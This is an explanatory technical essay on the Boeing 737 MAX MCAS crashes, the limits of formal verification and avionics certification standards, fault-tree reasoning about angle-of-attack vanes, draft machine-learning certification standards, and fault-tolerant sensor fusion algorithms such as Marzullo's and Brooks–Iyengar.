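Replacing the sensor exchanged a fault the aircraft could detect for one it could not. The old sensor had a broken wire, and the air data unit had reported its signal as out of range. The new sensor's wiring was intact, so the unit marked its wrong values as valid. The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous".

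Indonesia's investigators concluded that the repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. The critical paper *Boeing 737 MAX: Still Not Fixed* retraces their work. The sensor contains two resolvers, which measure the vane's rotation independently. At the shop, investigators found that one wrong switch setting on the calibration instrument could give both resolvers the same 25-degree error, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The engineer in Denpasar lacked the recommended test equipment and used an alternative test. Later trials showed that this test could have revealed the error, but he had not recorded the result, and the photographs he gave the investigators showed another aircraft.

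On the next flight, that evening, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, but did not report the trim problem, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with 189 people on board. The stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the speeds and altitudes on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS activated. The captain countered it with the trim switches more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. AirInsight recounts that the aircraft began its final dive into the Java Sea seconds after the first officer said "I have control". Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, so neither pilot knew it existed.

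In simulator sessions that December, test pilots found that they could not hold altitude with the column alone if short trim inputs let the MCAS movements add up. One of the nine contributing factors listed in the Indonesian report is that the assumptions about the crew's response, "even though consistent with current industry guidelines, turned out to be incorrect". The report adds that, based on these assumptions, MCAS's reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements", according to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew*. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that the rules need repair if an aircraft can comply with them and crash twice in five months.

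A missing alert was another factor. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds, but the display software showed the message only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Checking the software against the intended requirement could have caught this mistake. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have pointed the pilots and mechanics to the vanes.

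### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to their flight manuals telling pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved without their command. Ethiopian Airlines added the procedure, and its pilots used the switches, but their aircraft still crashed.

The aircraft took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Just after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees within three quarters of a second, while the right vane's never exceeded 15.3. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the false value set off the stall warning on the captain's side and distorted the airspeed and altitude calculated there. It also raised the calculated minimum speed so far that the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate.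 When the airspeeds calculated on the two sides differed too much, the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The pilots received no explicit alert of this, and the engines stayed near take-off thrust.

The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds, and the flaps finished retracting four seconds later. MCAS then gave four commands. The report gives the stabiliser's position in units from 0, fully nose-down, to 17.

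| Start and duration | What came before | Stabiliser | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00, 9 s | Autopilot off, flaps up | 4.6 to 2.1 | Pulled with about 90 lb of force, then trimmed up for 2 s, to 2.3 |
| 05:40:22, about 7 s | 5 s since the last trim input | Down, then back to 2.3 | Trimmed up for 9 s, then used the cutout switches |
| 05:40:43 | 5 s since the last trim input | No movement | Pulled together and tried the hand wheel |
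| 05:43:21, 5 s | Motor reconnected, 5 s since the last trim input | 2.3 to 1.0 | Pulled, but could not stop the dive |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units. The aircraft was already flying at 332 knots and soon passed its limit of 340. For two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled with an average force of 94 lb. The first officer tried the hand wheel and said it was not working. At high speed, the air presses harder on the stabiliser, which makes the wheel harder to turn. The pilots apparently switched the motor back on, gave two short trim inputs and tried to engage the autopilot. Five seconds after the last trim input, MCAS activated for the last time. The recording ended 23 seconds later with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon.

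### A proof that would have held on both flights

Nobody formally verified MCAS. Even for the revised software of 2020, the FAA describes safety analyses, tracing of requirements and tests in simulators and in flight, but no mathematical proof. Suppose, though, that somebody had proved that the original code followed this rule:

command nose-down ⇔ autopilot off, and flaps up, and MCAS armed, and measured AOA > threshold(Mach)

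"Armed" means MCAS has not acted since its last reset. MCAS resets when the measured angle falls well below the threshold, or five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switches.

On Ethiopian 302, the measured angle was far above the threshold almost from lift-off. MCAS gave no command while the flaps were out or the autopilot was on, which is what the rule requires. It acted when both conditions cleared at 05:40:00, and then each time five seconds had passed since a trim input. The third command also conforms, although the stabiliser didn't move, because the rule covers only the software's output. On Lion Air 610, the left vane read 21 degrees too high, and the same rule produced the same cycle. The proof would have remained valid until both aircraft hit the ground. (The flight recorder has no separate signal for MCAS, and investigators identify its commands partly by these conditions,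 so the match is not an independent test of the code.)

Boeing wanted more from MCAS than this rule. The House committee's staff concluded that MCAS failed to meet its design requirements, which included not interfering with piloting the aircraft or with recovery from a dive. In the four-variable model, the rule belongs to SOF, the software, and these requirements belong to REQ, the behaviour of the whole system.

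A specification that names the true angle of attack would have exposed the problem with the vane. It could allow a small margin m for measurement error:

command nose-down ⇒ true AOA > threshold(Mach) − m

A verifier would reject this at once, with a counterexample such as a true angle of 5 degrees and a measured angle of 75. The proof succeeds only with the added premise that the measured angle never exceeds the true one by more than m. With a single vane, this means that nothing may bend, break or miscalibrate it, which no engineer could have guaranteed. Repeating the proof after each design change would also have shown that removing the load-factor trigger allowed a faulty vane to violate the specification in level flight, and not only during hard manoeuvres.

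Boeing might still have kept the design, since it knew that vanes could fail and relied on the pilots to respond. Justifying that would require a proof that the aircraft stays controllable whatever the vane reads, and the proof would need a model of the pilots. If the modelled pilots respond within three seconds and fully reverse each movement, the stabiliser is never more than 0.8 degrees out of place, and the proof succeeds. On Ethiopian 302, however, the first command moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units and the captain's first trim input recovered only 0.2. If the model allows such responses, there is a counterexample after a few cycles. The result would therefore have depended on an assumption about pilots that Boeing had not tested against repeated activations.

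### Crews, maintenance and wiring

Investigators disagree about how much the crews could have done. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from the previous evening's flight that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could handle the failure with existing procedures. But the crew on that earlier flight had help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and was the only one of the three crews to land. Indonesian investigators criticised the pilots of Lion Air 610 for poor communication and poor handling of checklists, weaknesses they said had shown up in training.

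The Ethiopian report gives repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause and calls them "unrecoverable", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. In its comments on the draft, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. Ethiopia left these comments out, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. France's BEA also published comments, which Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* describes as highly unusual.

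The recorded data partly support this argument. The electric trim worked until the crew disconnected it, and holding the switch for longer would have brought the stabiliser back towards 4.6. Less thrust would have made the hand wheel easier to turn. But the pilots had only 38 seconds between the first MCAS command and the cutout, with a shaking control column, false speeds on one side and ground-proximity warnings. The first officer had 361 hours of flying experience. An assessment that relies on pilots to counter a failure has to cover crews like this one.

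*Still Not Fixed* raises a different objection, that investigators neglected electrical causes. Both aircraft were new and had unexplained electrical faults before they crashed. On the Lion Air aircraft, six circuit breakers had tripped while it was parked. The paper also points out that nobody saw the repair shop make a calibration error, and that divers never recovered the sensor. Investigators showed only that such an error was possible, but the final report treats it as established.

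For Lion Air, the evidence still suggests that the replacement sensor was at fault. The 21-degree difference appeared on both flights after the replacement and on none before it. The broken wire in the old sensor can explain many of the earlier warnings, but not the circuit breakers.

The Ethiopian case is less clear. The investigators there note that a bird strike cannot explain earlier problems with the autopilot, altitude display and auxiliary power unit, but this does not rule out a bird strike on the day of the crash. The NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the vane and broken it off. A warning about the left vane's heater came on about five seconds after the readings diverged, which fits an impact, since breaking off the vane would also break its heating circuit. An electrical fault could also have stopped the heater, but losing heat does not by itself make a vane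 jump to 74.5 degrees.

The FAA's review found that some of the wires that control the stabiliser ran too close together, and Boeing had to separate them in 12 areas of the aircraft. A short circuit there could move the stabiliser directly but would not explain a false reading from a vane.

### The corrections of 2020

In November 2020, the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again with new software. MCAS now receives both vanes' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The readings differed by 21 degrees on one accident flight and by at least 49 degrees on the other.

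If the vanes agree, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. For example, if the previous result is 3 degrees and one vane stays at 3 while the other swings between 1 and 5, the median remains 3, so the swings have no effect.

MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and using the trim switches no longer re-arms it. It activates only if the measured angle rises above the threshold after the autopilot is off and the flaps are up. On Ethiopian 302, the vane was already reading too high before the flaps were up, so this rule alone would have prevented the first command. The software also switches MCAS off if the stabiliser moves too far from its position at the first activation, so the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

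With these changes, proving the specification about the true angle no longer requires assuming that a particular vane works, only that the two don't both fail in a similar way. The middle value always lies between the two current readings. If at least one vane is accurate to within 1 degree, say, and the two agree to within 5.5 degrees, the value MCAS uses is at most 6.5 degrees from the true angle.

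Two vanes can freeze at similar angles, as happened on Lufthansa 1829. If they freeze at a normal cruise angle, MCAS does not act when it should, and the column feels too light near a stall. Tests showed that the aircraft's stall behaviour met the rules even without MCAS. If both vanes read too high, MCAS may still activate when it should not, but its commands are limited enough that the pilots keep control.

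MCAS still relies on a single vane in one case, when an air data unit detects a broken circuit in the other sensor. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a false activation could then move the stabiliser only once, by up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA also now requires that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure.

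### A calculated angle of attack

On 20 October 2026, the FAA certified the 737-10, the largest version of the 737 MAX. Boeing (2026) lists an "enhanced Angle-of-Attack system" among the aircraft's safety improvements. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), any newly certificated 737 must have the enhanced protections from October 2027, and airlines must update existing 737 MAX aircraft by October 2029. The required changes also let pilots silence stall and overspeed warnings, whereas on Ethiopian 302 the false stall warning continued almost to the end of the flight.

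US law describes the system as "synthetic", meaning that software calculates an additional angle of attack from other flight data instead of measuring it with a third vane. The software can subtract the flight-path angle from the pitch, which would have exposed the frozen vanes on XL Airways 888T. It can also use the aircraft's weight, speed and acceleration to calculate what angle would produce the necessary lift.

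When the pilots of Ethiopian 302 used the cutout switches, the nose was about 2.5 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft was climbing at 350 ft a minute at 332 knots, a flight path of about 0.6 degrees. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack was therefore about 2 degrees, but the left vane read roughly 50 degrees or more. The 2020 software could have detected that the vanes disagreed and switched MCAS off, but this calculated value would also have shown which vane was wrong.

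For this to work, the calculation must not depend on the vane it checks. On Ethiopian 302, the false angle of attack had also distorted the left airspeed, which showed 308 knots instead of 332. The lift needed at a given weight does not depend on airspeed, so a calculation using the lower speed would give a lift coefficient about 16% too high, and therefore too large an angle of attack. This hardly matters when the vane is wrong by 50 degrees, but with a smaller vane error, the calculated angle would shift in the same direction as the false reading, making the faulty vane harder to detect.

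## How avionics certification divides software from sensor hardware

An angle-of-attack reading starts at a vane, passes through electronics that turn it into a number, and reaches software that acts on it. The FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, so it approves the software only as part of a particular aircraft. But the detailed checks follow a separate standard for each part of the path, and the parts often come from different companies.

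| Standard | What engineers check | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B and ARP4761A | The aircraft's functions and the effects of their failure | Severity classes and probability limits |
| DO-178C, with DO-333 for formal proofs | Software | Requirements from the system's designers |
| DO-254 | Complex electronics, such as programmable chips | Requirements from the system's designers |
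| DO-160 | Finished units of equipment | Standard test conditions, such as heat, vibration and moisture |
| Technical standard order C54 | Stall warning equipment, including the vane | A minimum performance standard |

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the ARP documents, and the US standards body RTCA publishes the DO documents. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issues equivalent documents under its own numbers.

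### Severity classes and probability limits

The work starts with the whole aircraft. Under ARP4754B and ARP4761A, engineers list the ways in which each function could fail and judge how bad the effects would be. For stall protection, the list would include pushing the nose down in normal flight. Each entry is a failure condition, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment, sorts these conditions into five classes. The class also determines the software level in DO-178C:

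| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
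| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one in a billion. Nobody can confirm such a low rate by test flying, because a billion hours is about 36 times what all A330s and A340s had flown when investigators examined Qantas Flight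 72. Engineers have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of components.

Software has no comparable failure rate, because a program produces the same error whenever it gets the same inputs in the same state. The safety assessment therefore assigns it a level instead of a probability. Levels range from A, which has the strictest objectives, to E, which has none. The level determines how thoroughly engineers check a program against its requirements, but not what those requirements are.

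### From the requirements to the vane

DO-178C lists objectives without explaining why meeting them makes software safe enough. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructed that argument for the FAA. At level D, developers show that the software requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds more detailed requirements and the software's architecture, and levels B and A add more independent checking and stricter verification. Holloway and Graydon observed that the argument places "foundational reliance" on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If the system requirements specify a function that acts on one vane, software that implements it can pass at every level.

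DO-178C also calls for robustness tests, in which engineers feed the program abnormal inputs. These tests can catch crashes caused by out-of-range readings. But a false reading of 20 degrees looks like a real one, and the correct response to it depends on the requirements.

A formal proof has the same limitation. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-333, which explains how developers can use mathematical proofs to meet objectives in DO-178C. They cannot use DO-333 alone, so they still prove the software against requirements from the system's designers. A hypothetical proof that MCAS followed its activation rule would have fitted this scheme.

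Programmers sometimes have to add a requirement of their own, such as a rule to keep using the last good reading for one second. The standards call this a derived requirement. The programmers must report it to the system and safety engineers, who check whether it creates a hazard, according to Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*. The same applies to electronics under DO-254.

Environmental tests cover the physical equipment. Under FAA guidance, equipment should not operate in harsher conditions than it has qualified for. Engineers need to consider weather only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent establish, and a unit that passed all its tests may fail in worse conditions.

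The vane comes under a technical standard order for stall warning instruments. The FAA's *TSO Index of Articles* (2008) lists several angle-of-attack sensors under this order. The European version, EASA's *Stall Warning Instruments* (2003), uses an SAE standard from 1952, last revised in 1958, and adds some tests. Sealed components go through four cycles of half an hour in water at 85 °C and half an hour in water at 5 °C. Engineers then immerse them at low pressure and look for bubbles. The instrument must also indicate when it lacks adequate power. The order contains no software requirements. SAE's newer standard for this equipment dates from 1986, and SAE International's *Minimum Performance Standard Stall Warning Equipment* (2020) marks it as "stabilized", which means SAE no longer reviews it regularly.

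These tests help keep water out of a vane, but they cannot show whether an aircraft can still fly safely if the vane freezes anyway. The vane's manufacturer may not know which functions will use its readings. Only the safety assessment covers the vane, the software and the pilots together.

### A fault tree for two vanes

To calculate how often a failure condition will occur, engineers draw a fault tree. They put the condition at the top and work down to the component failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, they multiply the probabilities. If any one of several rare failures is enough, they add them.

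Suppose an aircraft has two vanes, and false readings from both in the same hour would be catastrophic. Each vane fails once in 100,000 hours. All rates in this example are invented.

| Branch | If all failures are independent | If 5% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| The vanes fail separately in the same hour | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ | (0.95 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One cause disables both vanes | 0 | 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
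| Either branch | 1 in 10 billion | about 5 in 10 million |

If the vanes fail independently, the design is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic condition, but if 5% of failures have a shared cause, it is about 500 times worse than the limit. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have an aircraft lose both vanes about three times every two years.

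Two vanes would meet the limit only if no more than about one failure in 11,000 had a shared cause. Showing this from experience would take records of tens of thousands of vane failures. Adding a different kind of check, such as an angle calculated from pitch and flight path, would be more practical. If that check missed one fault in 1,000, independently of the vanes, the total would fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the limit.

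The FAA's guidance would reject the two-vane design even without this calculation. It treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. To look for shared causes, engineers use three analyses:

- A zonal analysis examines equipment installed close together.
- A particular risk analysis covers outside events such as a bird strike, lightning or leaking fluid.
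- A common mode analysis looks for shared weaknesses in design, manufacturing and maintenance.

On XL Airways 888T, a zonal analysis might well have missed the connection between the two frozen vanes because they were far apart. A common mode analysis could have found it if someone had thought of careless rinsing. If nobody thinks of a shared cause, the engineers use the first column of the table and the design passes.

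The FAA warns that engineers who start from the components usually analyse only the most common failures, so they can also miss an unusual kind of failure in a single component. Its example is an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor for a signal. The repeated spikes on Qantas Flight 72 defeated the filter in a similar way, although they did not come from a known short circuit.

### How a hazard can get lost

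The severity class strongly affects the design. If a false reading could cause only a major failure condition, a single vane that fails once in 100,000 hours would meet the limit, the ban on single failures would not apply, and the software would need only level C. Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement as major, which made it easier to justify using one vane. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out that design, because one faulty vane could then cause a catastrophic condition. Developing the same software to level A would not have corrected the reliance on one vane, because the more thorough checks would have used the same requirements.

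The rating often depends on what pilots will do. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and can respond without excessive workload, the fault tree can treat their response as certain to succeed. Suppose instead that pilots fail to counter one in 100 false readings from a single vane, another invented figure. The catastrophic outcome then has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹, they could fail to counter only one in 10,000.

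The FAA cannot estimate crew errors, which is a good reason not to invent precise figures, but treating the errors as zero is also an assumption. An analysis should at least state the assumed pilot response and its timing, so that someone can test them in a simulator. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably act in time, and should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or do nothing.

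A design change can invalidate an assessment even if every part still meets its own standard. Removing the load-factor trigger from MCAS did not make the vane any worse, and programmers could implement the new requirement perfectly, but someone had to notice that the change affected the old hazard assessment. The FAA's guidance requires at least an assessment of how any modification affects the earlier safety analysis. The result can be a simple statement that the analysis still applies, so this safeguard depends on how carefully the engineers check.

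This analysis excludes deliberate interference. The FAA's definition of an external event includes ice and bird strikes but not sabotage or similar acts, and separate standards address the security of aircraft systems.

### The case for keeping the division

The division has practical advantages. A programmer does not need to be an expert on icing, and a vane manufacturer can sell one product for several aircraft. An independent team can also use written requirements to decide whether a program is correct without first settling how an aircraft should fly. No team could test every combination of software state, sensor fault and weather in a complete airliner.

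The safety record of airlines supports at least the software side. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, which suggests that the industry reliably builds what the requirements describe. They call the industry's methods slow and expensive, but say it knows how to apply them. The FAA also defends the wider system, and has kept the probability limits from the Concorde programme because they have continued to produce acceptable safety in service when combined with fail-safe design and engineering judgement.

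This record is a strong argument against replacing the software standards. It is weaker evidence that the safety assessment works well, since Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents to requirements validation and the steps before it. The record also reflects repairs made after incidents, such as the redesigned filter on the A330, so it does not measure how good the original assessments were. A single team responsible for everything would still have to make assumptions about ice and pilots. The more promising improvement is to make those assumptions explicit and recheck them whenever the design changes.

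### Rule changes since 2020

After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 115 led the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting technical details, failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them. The 2024 guidance implements that section.

The guidance accompanies a new rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. Its main target is latent failures, meaning failures that nobody detects when they happen. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft on which a latent failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise keep them as short as possible. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay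 hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show three things:

- Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
- Once one hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- The combined probability of the relevant hidden failures is at most 1 in 1,000.

Suppose one of the invented vanes is a backup whose failure stays hidden until the next check. At one failure per 100,000 hours, a check every 100 hours keeps the probability of a hidden failure within 1 in 1,000. The other vane fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the remaining risk is also just acceptable. But multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁸, ten times the catastrophic limit. Meeting that limit would require a check every 10 hours, and the calculation would still be wrong if a single cause could make both vanes fail. A monitor that continuously compares the vanes would be better because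 it could reveal the fault as soon as they disagreed.

The new rule brings US requirements close to the European ones that EASA adopted in January 2020. Both follow recommendations that an international working group completed in 2010. The US rule applies to new type-certificate applications, so existing designs do not automatically have to meet it. The rule alone would not have prevented the MCAS error, because the strictest requirements apply only if the manufacturer recognises that a condition is catastrophic.

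According to AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*, another 2024 rule requires manufacturers that hold both the design and production approvals for a product to run a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling hazards. Such a system could help information about a design change reach the people responsible for the safety assessment. The standards are also still developing. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice*, issued in June 2026, gives additional advice on applying ARP4754B.

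### Standards for machine learning

Neural networks do not fit easily into DO-178C. Programmers normally write code to meet a requirement, and reviewers can trace each part of the code back to it. But a neural network's behaviour comes from training data, and nobody can trace the network's individual parameters to requirements. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on this problem in 2019. It has been drafting a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

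SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation of a draft, describes a cautious first edition. It covers only supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and the model must not keep learning in service. Developers still need the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for software above level C. This limit excludes machine learning from software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, unless the system's design reduces the level that the learned part needs.

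The draft standard also keeps the division between software and sensors. It treats a model in service as software that is either correct and approved or incorrect and not approved. It treats sensors as "random hardware", so their failures belong in the existing safety assessment. Data quality requirements come from the system level, as they do for conventional software.

This arrangement works better for a vane that breaks at a known average rate than for small errors that a sensor's specification permits. Bearing errors of a few degrees, which can occur without any hardware failure, could lead an aircraft guided by the ACAS Xu networks into a collision. To cover these errors, system engineers would have to state their size and persistence in the data requirements, and developers would have to test the network against them. A model trained only on readings from working vanes may also respond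 unpredictably to a frozen one. Someone at the system level must therefore decide whether to include frozen readings in the training and test data or have another component remove them first.

EASA's own preliminary guidance calls for evidence that a model generalises beyond its training data and behaves stably throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which developers designed it, including rare and extreme cases. Christensen and colleagues note in their account of the guidance that a finite set of tests cannot establish correctness for every possible input.

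A safety net that stores corrections wherever a collision-avoidance network disagrees with its original table may solve the problem of tracing the network's behaviour. If the table can serve as the formal specification, as earlier work argued, then checking the combined system against every entry amounts to exhaustive verification against the requirements. This check does not address false inputs.

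The new standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and in August Christensen and colleagues called the standard "forthcoming". The first edition will not cover information security or human factors, which EUROCAE plans to address in separate reports by the end of 2026. EUROCAE also plans to publish supporting information for ED-324 and an analysis of what reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) would require, both by June 2027.

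## Sensor fusion algorithms with proven error bounds

Sensor fusion combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate. Averaging is a poor method if a sensor may be faulty, because one false reading can shift the average by any amount. On Qantas Flight 72, readings of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees averaged about 26. Many machines use a Kalman filter, which weights each reading by how precise the designer expects it to be, but a single sensor can dominate that result too. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes devices that estimate tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. An attacker can falsify the combined estimate by spoofing only the dominant sensor.

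Since the 1980s, computer scientists have developed fusion algorithms with a stronger guarantee. The range these algorithms calculate is proven to contain the true value as long as no more than a stated number of sensors are faulty. The faulty sensors may behave in any way, so nobody has to predict spikes, drifts or frozen values.

### Marzullo's algorithm

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval. If a thermometer shows 20 degrees and is accurate to half a degree, its interval runs from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees. A sensor is faulty if its interval doesn't contain the true value. The interval also has to allow for delay. If the temperature can change by up to 0.1 degrees a second, the interval for a ten-second-old reading needs an extra degree at each end.

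The designer chooses f, the largest number of faulty sensors that the system should tolerate out of a total of n. The algorithm finds the lowest and the highest point that lie in at least n − f of the intervals, and returns the range between them. Suppose four sensors report [8, 12], [11, 13], [10, 12] and [14, 15], and f is 1. The software then needs the points that lie in at least three intervals. It sorts the ends of the intervals and moves up the scale, adding one to a count where an interval begins and subtracting one where an interval ends:

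| Part of the scale | Number of intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 1 |
| 10 to 11 | 2 |
| 11 to 12 | 3 |
| 12 to 13 | 1 |
| 13 to 14 | 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 |

The result is [11, 12]. The fourth sensor's interval does not overlap it, so that sensor must be faulty. The method is fast even with many sensors, and computers use a refined version of it to set their clocks over the internet.

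The proof that the result contains the true value is short. At most f of the n sensors are faulty, so at least n − f are working. Every working sensor's interval contains the true value, which therefore lies in at least n − f intervals. The result includes every point that lies in at least n − f intervals, so it includes the true value.

*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) checks this argument with PVS, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. PVS requires the user to state every assumption, and Rushby's axioms include two about the sensors: a working sensor's interval contains the true value, and no more than f sensors are faulty. PVS cannot check whether these axioms are true of a particular aircraft.

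A controller that receives an interval also needs different rules. Marzullo gives the example of a relief valve that should open when the pressure exceeds a limit. If the limit falls inside the interval, the controller cannot determine whether the pressure has exceeded it. To prevent an explosion, the valve should open if any point in the interval is above the limit. It will sometimes open unnecessarily, and will do so more often when the interval is wider.

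### Limits on the width

A higher f makes the algorithm more tolerant but can also make its result wider. In the example with four sensors, the result is [10, 12] if f is 2 and [8, 15] if f is 3. If f is 0, there is no result, because no point lies in all four intervals. Marzullo proved how wide the result can get:

| Value of f | Limit on the width of the result |
|---|---|
| Less than n/3 | No wider than the interval of some working sensor |
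| At least n/3 but less than n/2 | No wider than the interval of some sensor, which may be faulty |
| n/2 or more | No limit |

This is because each end of the result lies in at least n − f of the n intervals, and any two groups of n − f intervals share at least n − 2f of them. If f is less than n/2, at least one interval contains both ends, so the result cannot be wider than that interval. If f is less than n/3, more than f intervals contain both ends, and at least one of these must come from a working sensor.

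Tolerating one faulty sensor therefore takes four sensors for the stronger limit and three for the weaker one. Suppose the true value is 10, two working sensors report [9, 10] and [10, 11], and a faulty one reports [0, 100]. The fused interval is [9, 11], twice as wide as either working sensor's interval. This is the maximum width, because Ivanov, Pajic and Lee proved in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* that if f is less than n/2, the fused interval is never wider than the combined width of the two widest working intervals.

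If f is n/2 or more, the two groups may have no interval in common. With four sensors and f set to 2, two readings near 10 and two near 1,000 produce a result that covers everything in between. Such a result is useless, although it still contains the true value. (An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, states that the result may also miss the true value in this case. Rushby's proof rules that out unless more than f sensors are faulty.)

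A fault is much easier to tolerate when the sensor reports it. The software ignores that sensor and reduces both n and f by one. If every faulty sensor reports its fault, one working sensor is enough.

Rushby also warns that a tiny change in one reading can make Marzullo's result jump. Suppose f is 1 and the intervals are [8, 12], [10, 14], [11, 14] and [14.1, 16]. Marzullo's result is [11, 12]. If the fourth interval moves down by 0.1, the point 14 lies in three intervals and the result becomes [11, 14]. In a controller, such a jump could jolt the machine. Rushby prefers an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier, whose result runs from the (f + 1)th highest lower end to the (f + 1)th lowest upper end. This gives [11, 14] before and after the shift. The alternative always contains Marzullo's result, and therefore the true value, but it is sometimes wider.

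### The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm

Many controllers need a single number. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, published in 1996, returns one along with Marzullo's interval. Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, illustrate it with five sensors, one of them faulty. In order of their lower ends, the intervals are [0, 3.2], [0.8, 2.8], [1.4, 4.6], [1.5, 4.5] and [2.7, 6.7]. The software keeps the parts of the scale that lie in at least four intervals:

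| Part of the scale | Midpoint | Number of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.7 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 2.7 to 2.8 | 2.75 | 5 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 3.0 | 4 |

It then averages the midpoints, weighting each by the number of intervals:

(4 × 2.1 + 5 × 2.75 + 4 × 3.0) / 13 ≈ 2.63

The weights are larger for values on which more sensors agree. This is sensible if agreement usually means accuracy, but it does not minimise the worst-case error. The true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.2, so the estimate of 2.63 could be off by up to 1.13. Using the midpoint of that range, 2.35, would reduce the maximum error to 0.85.

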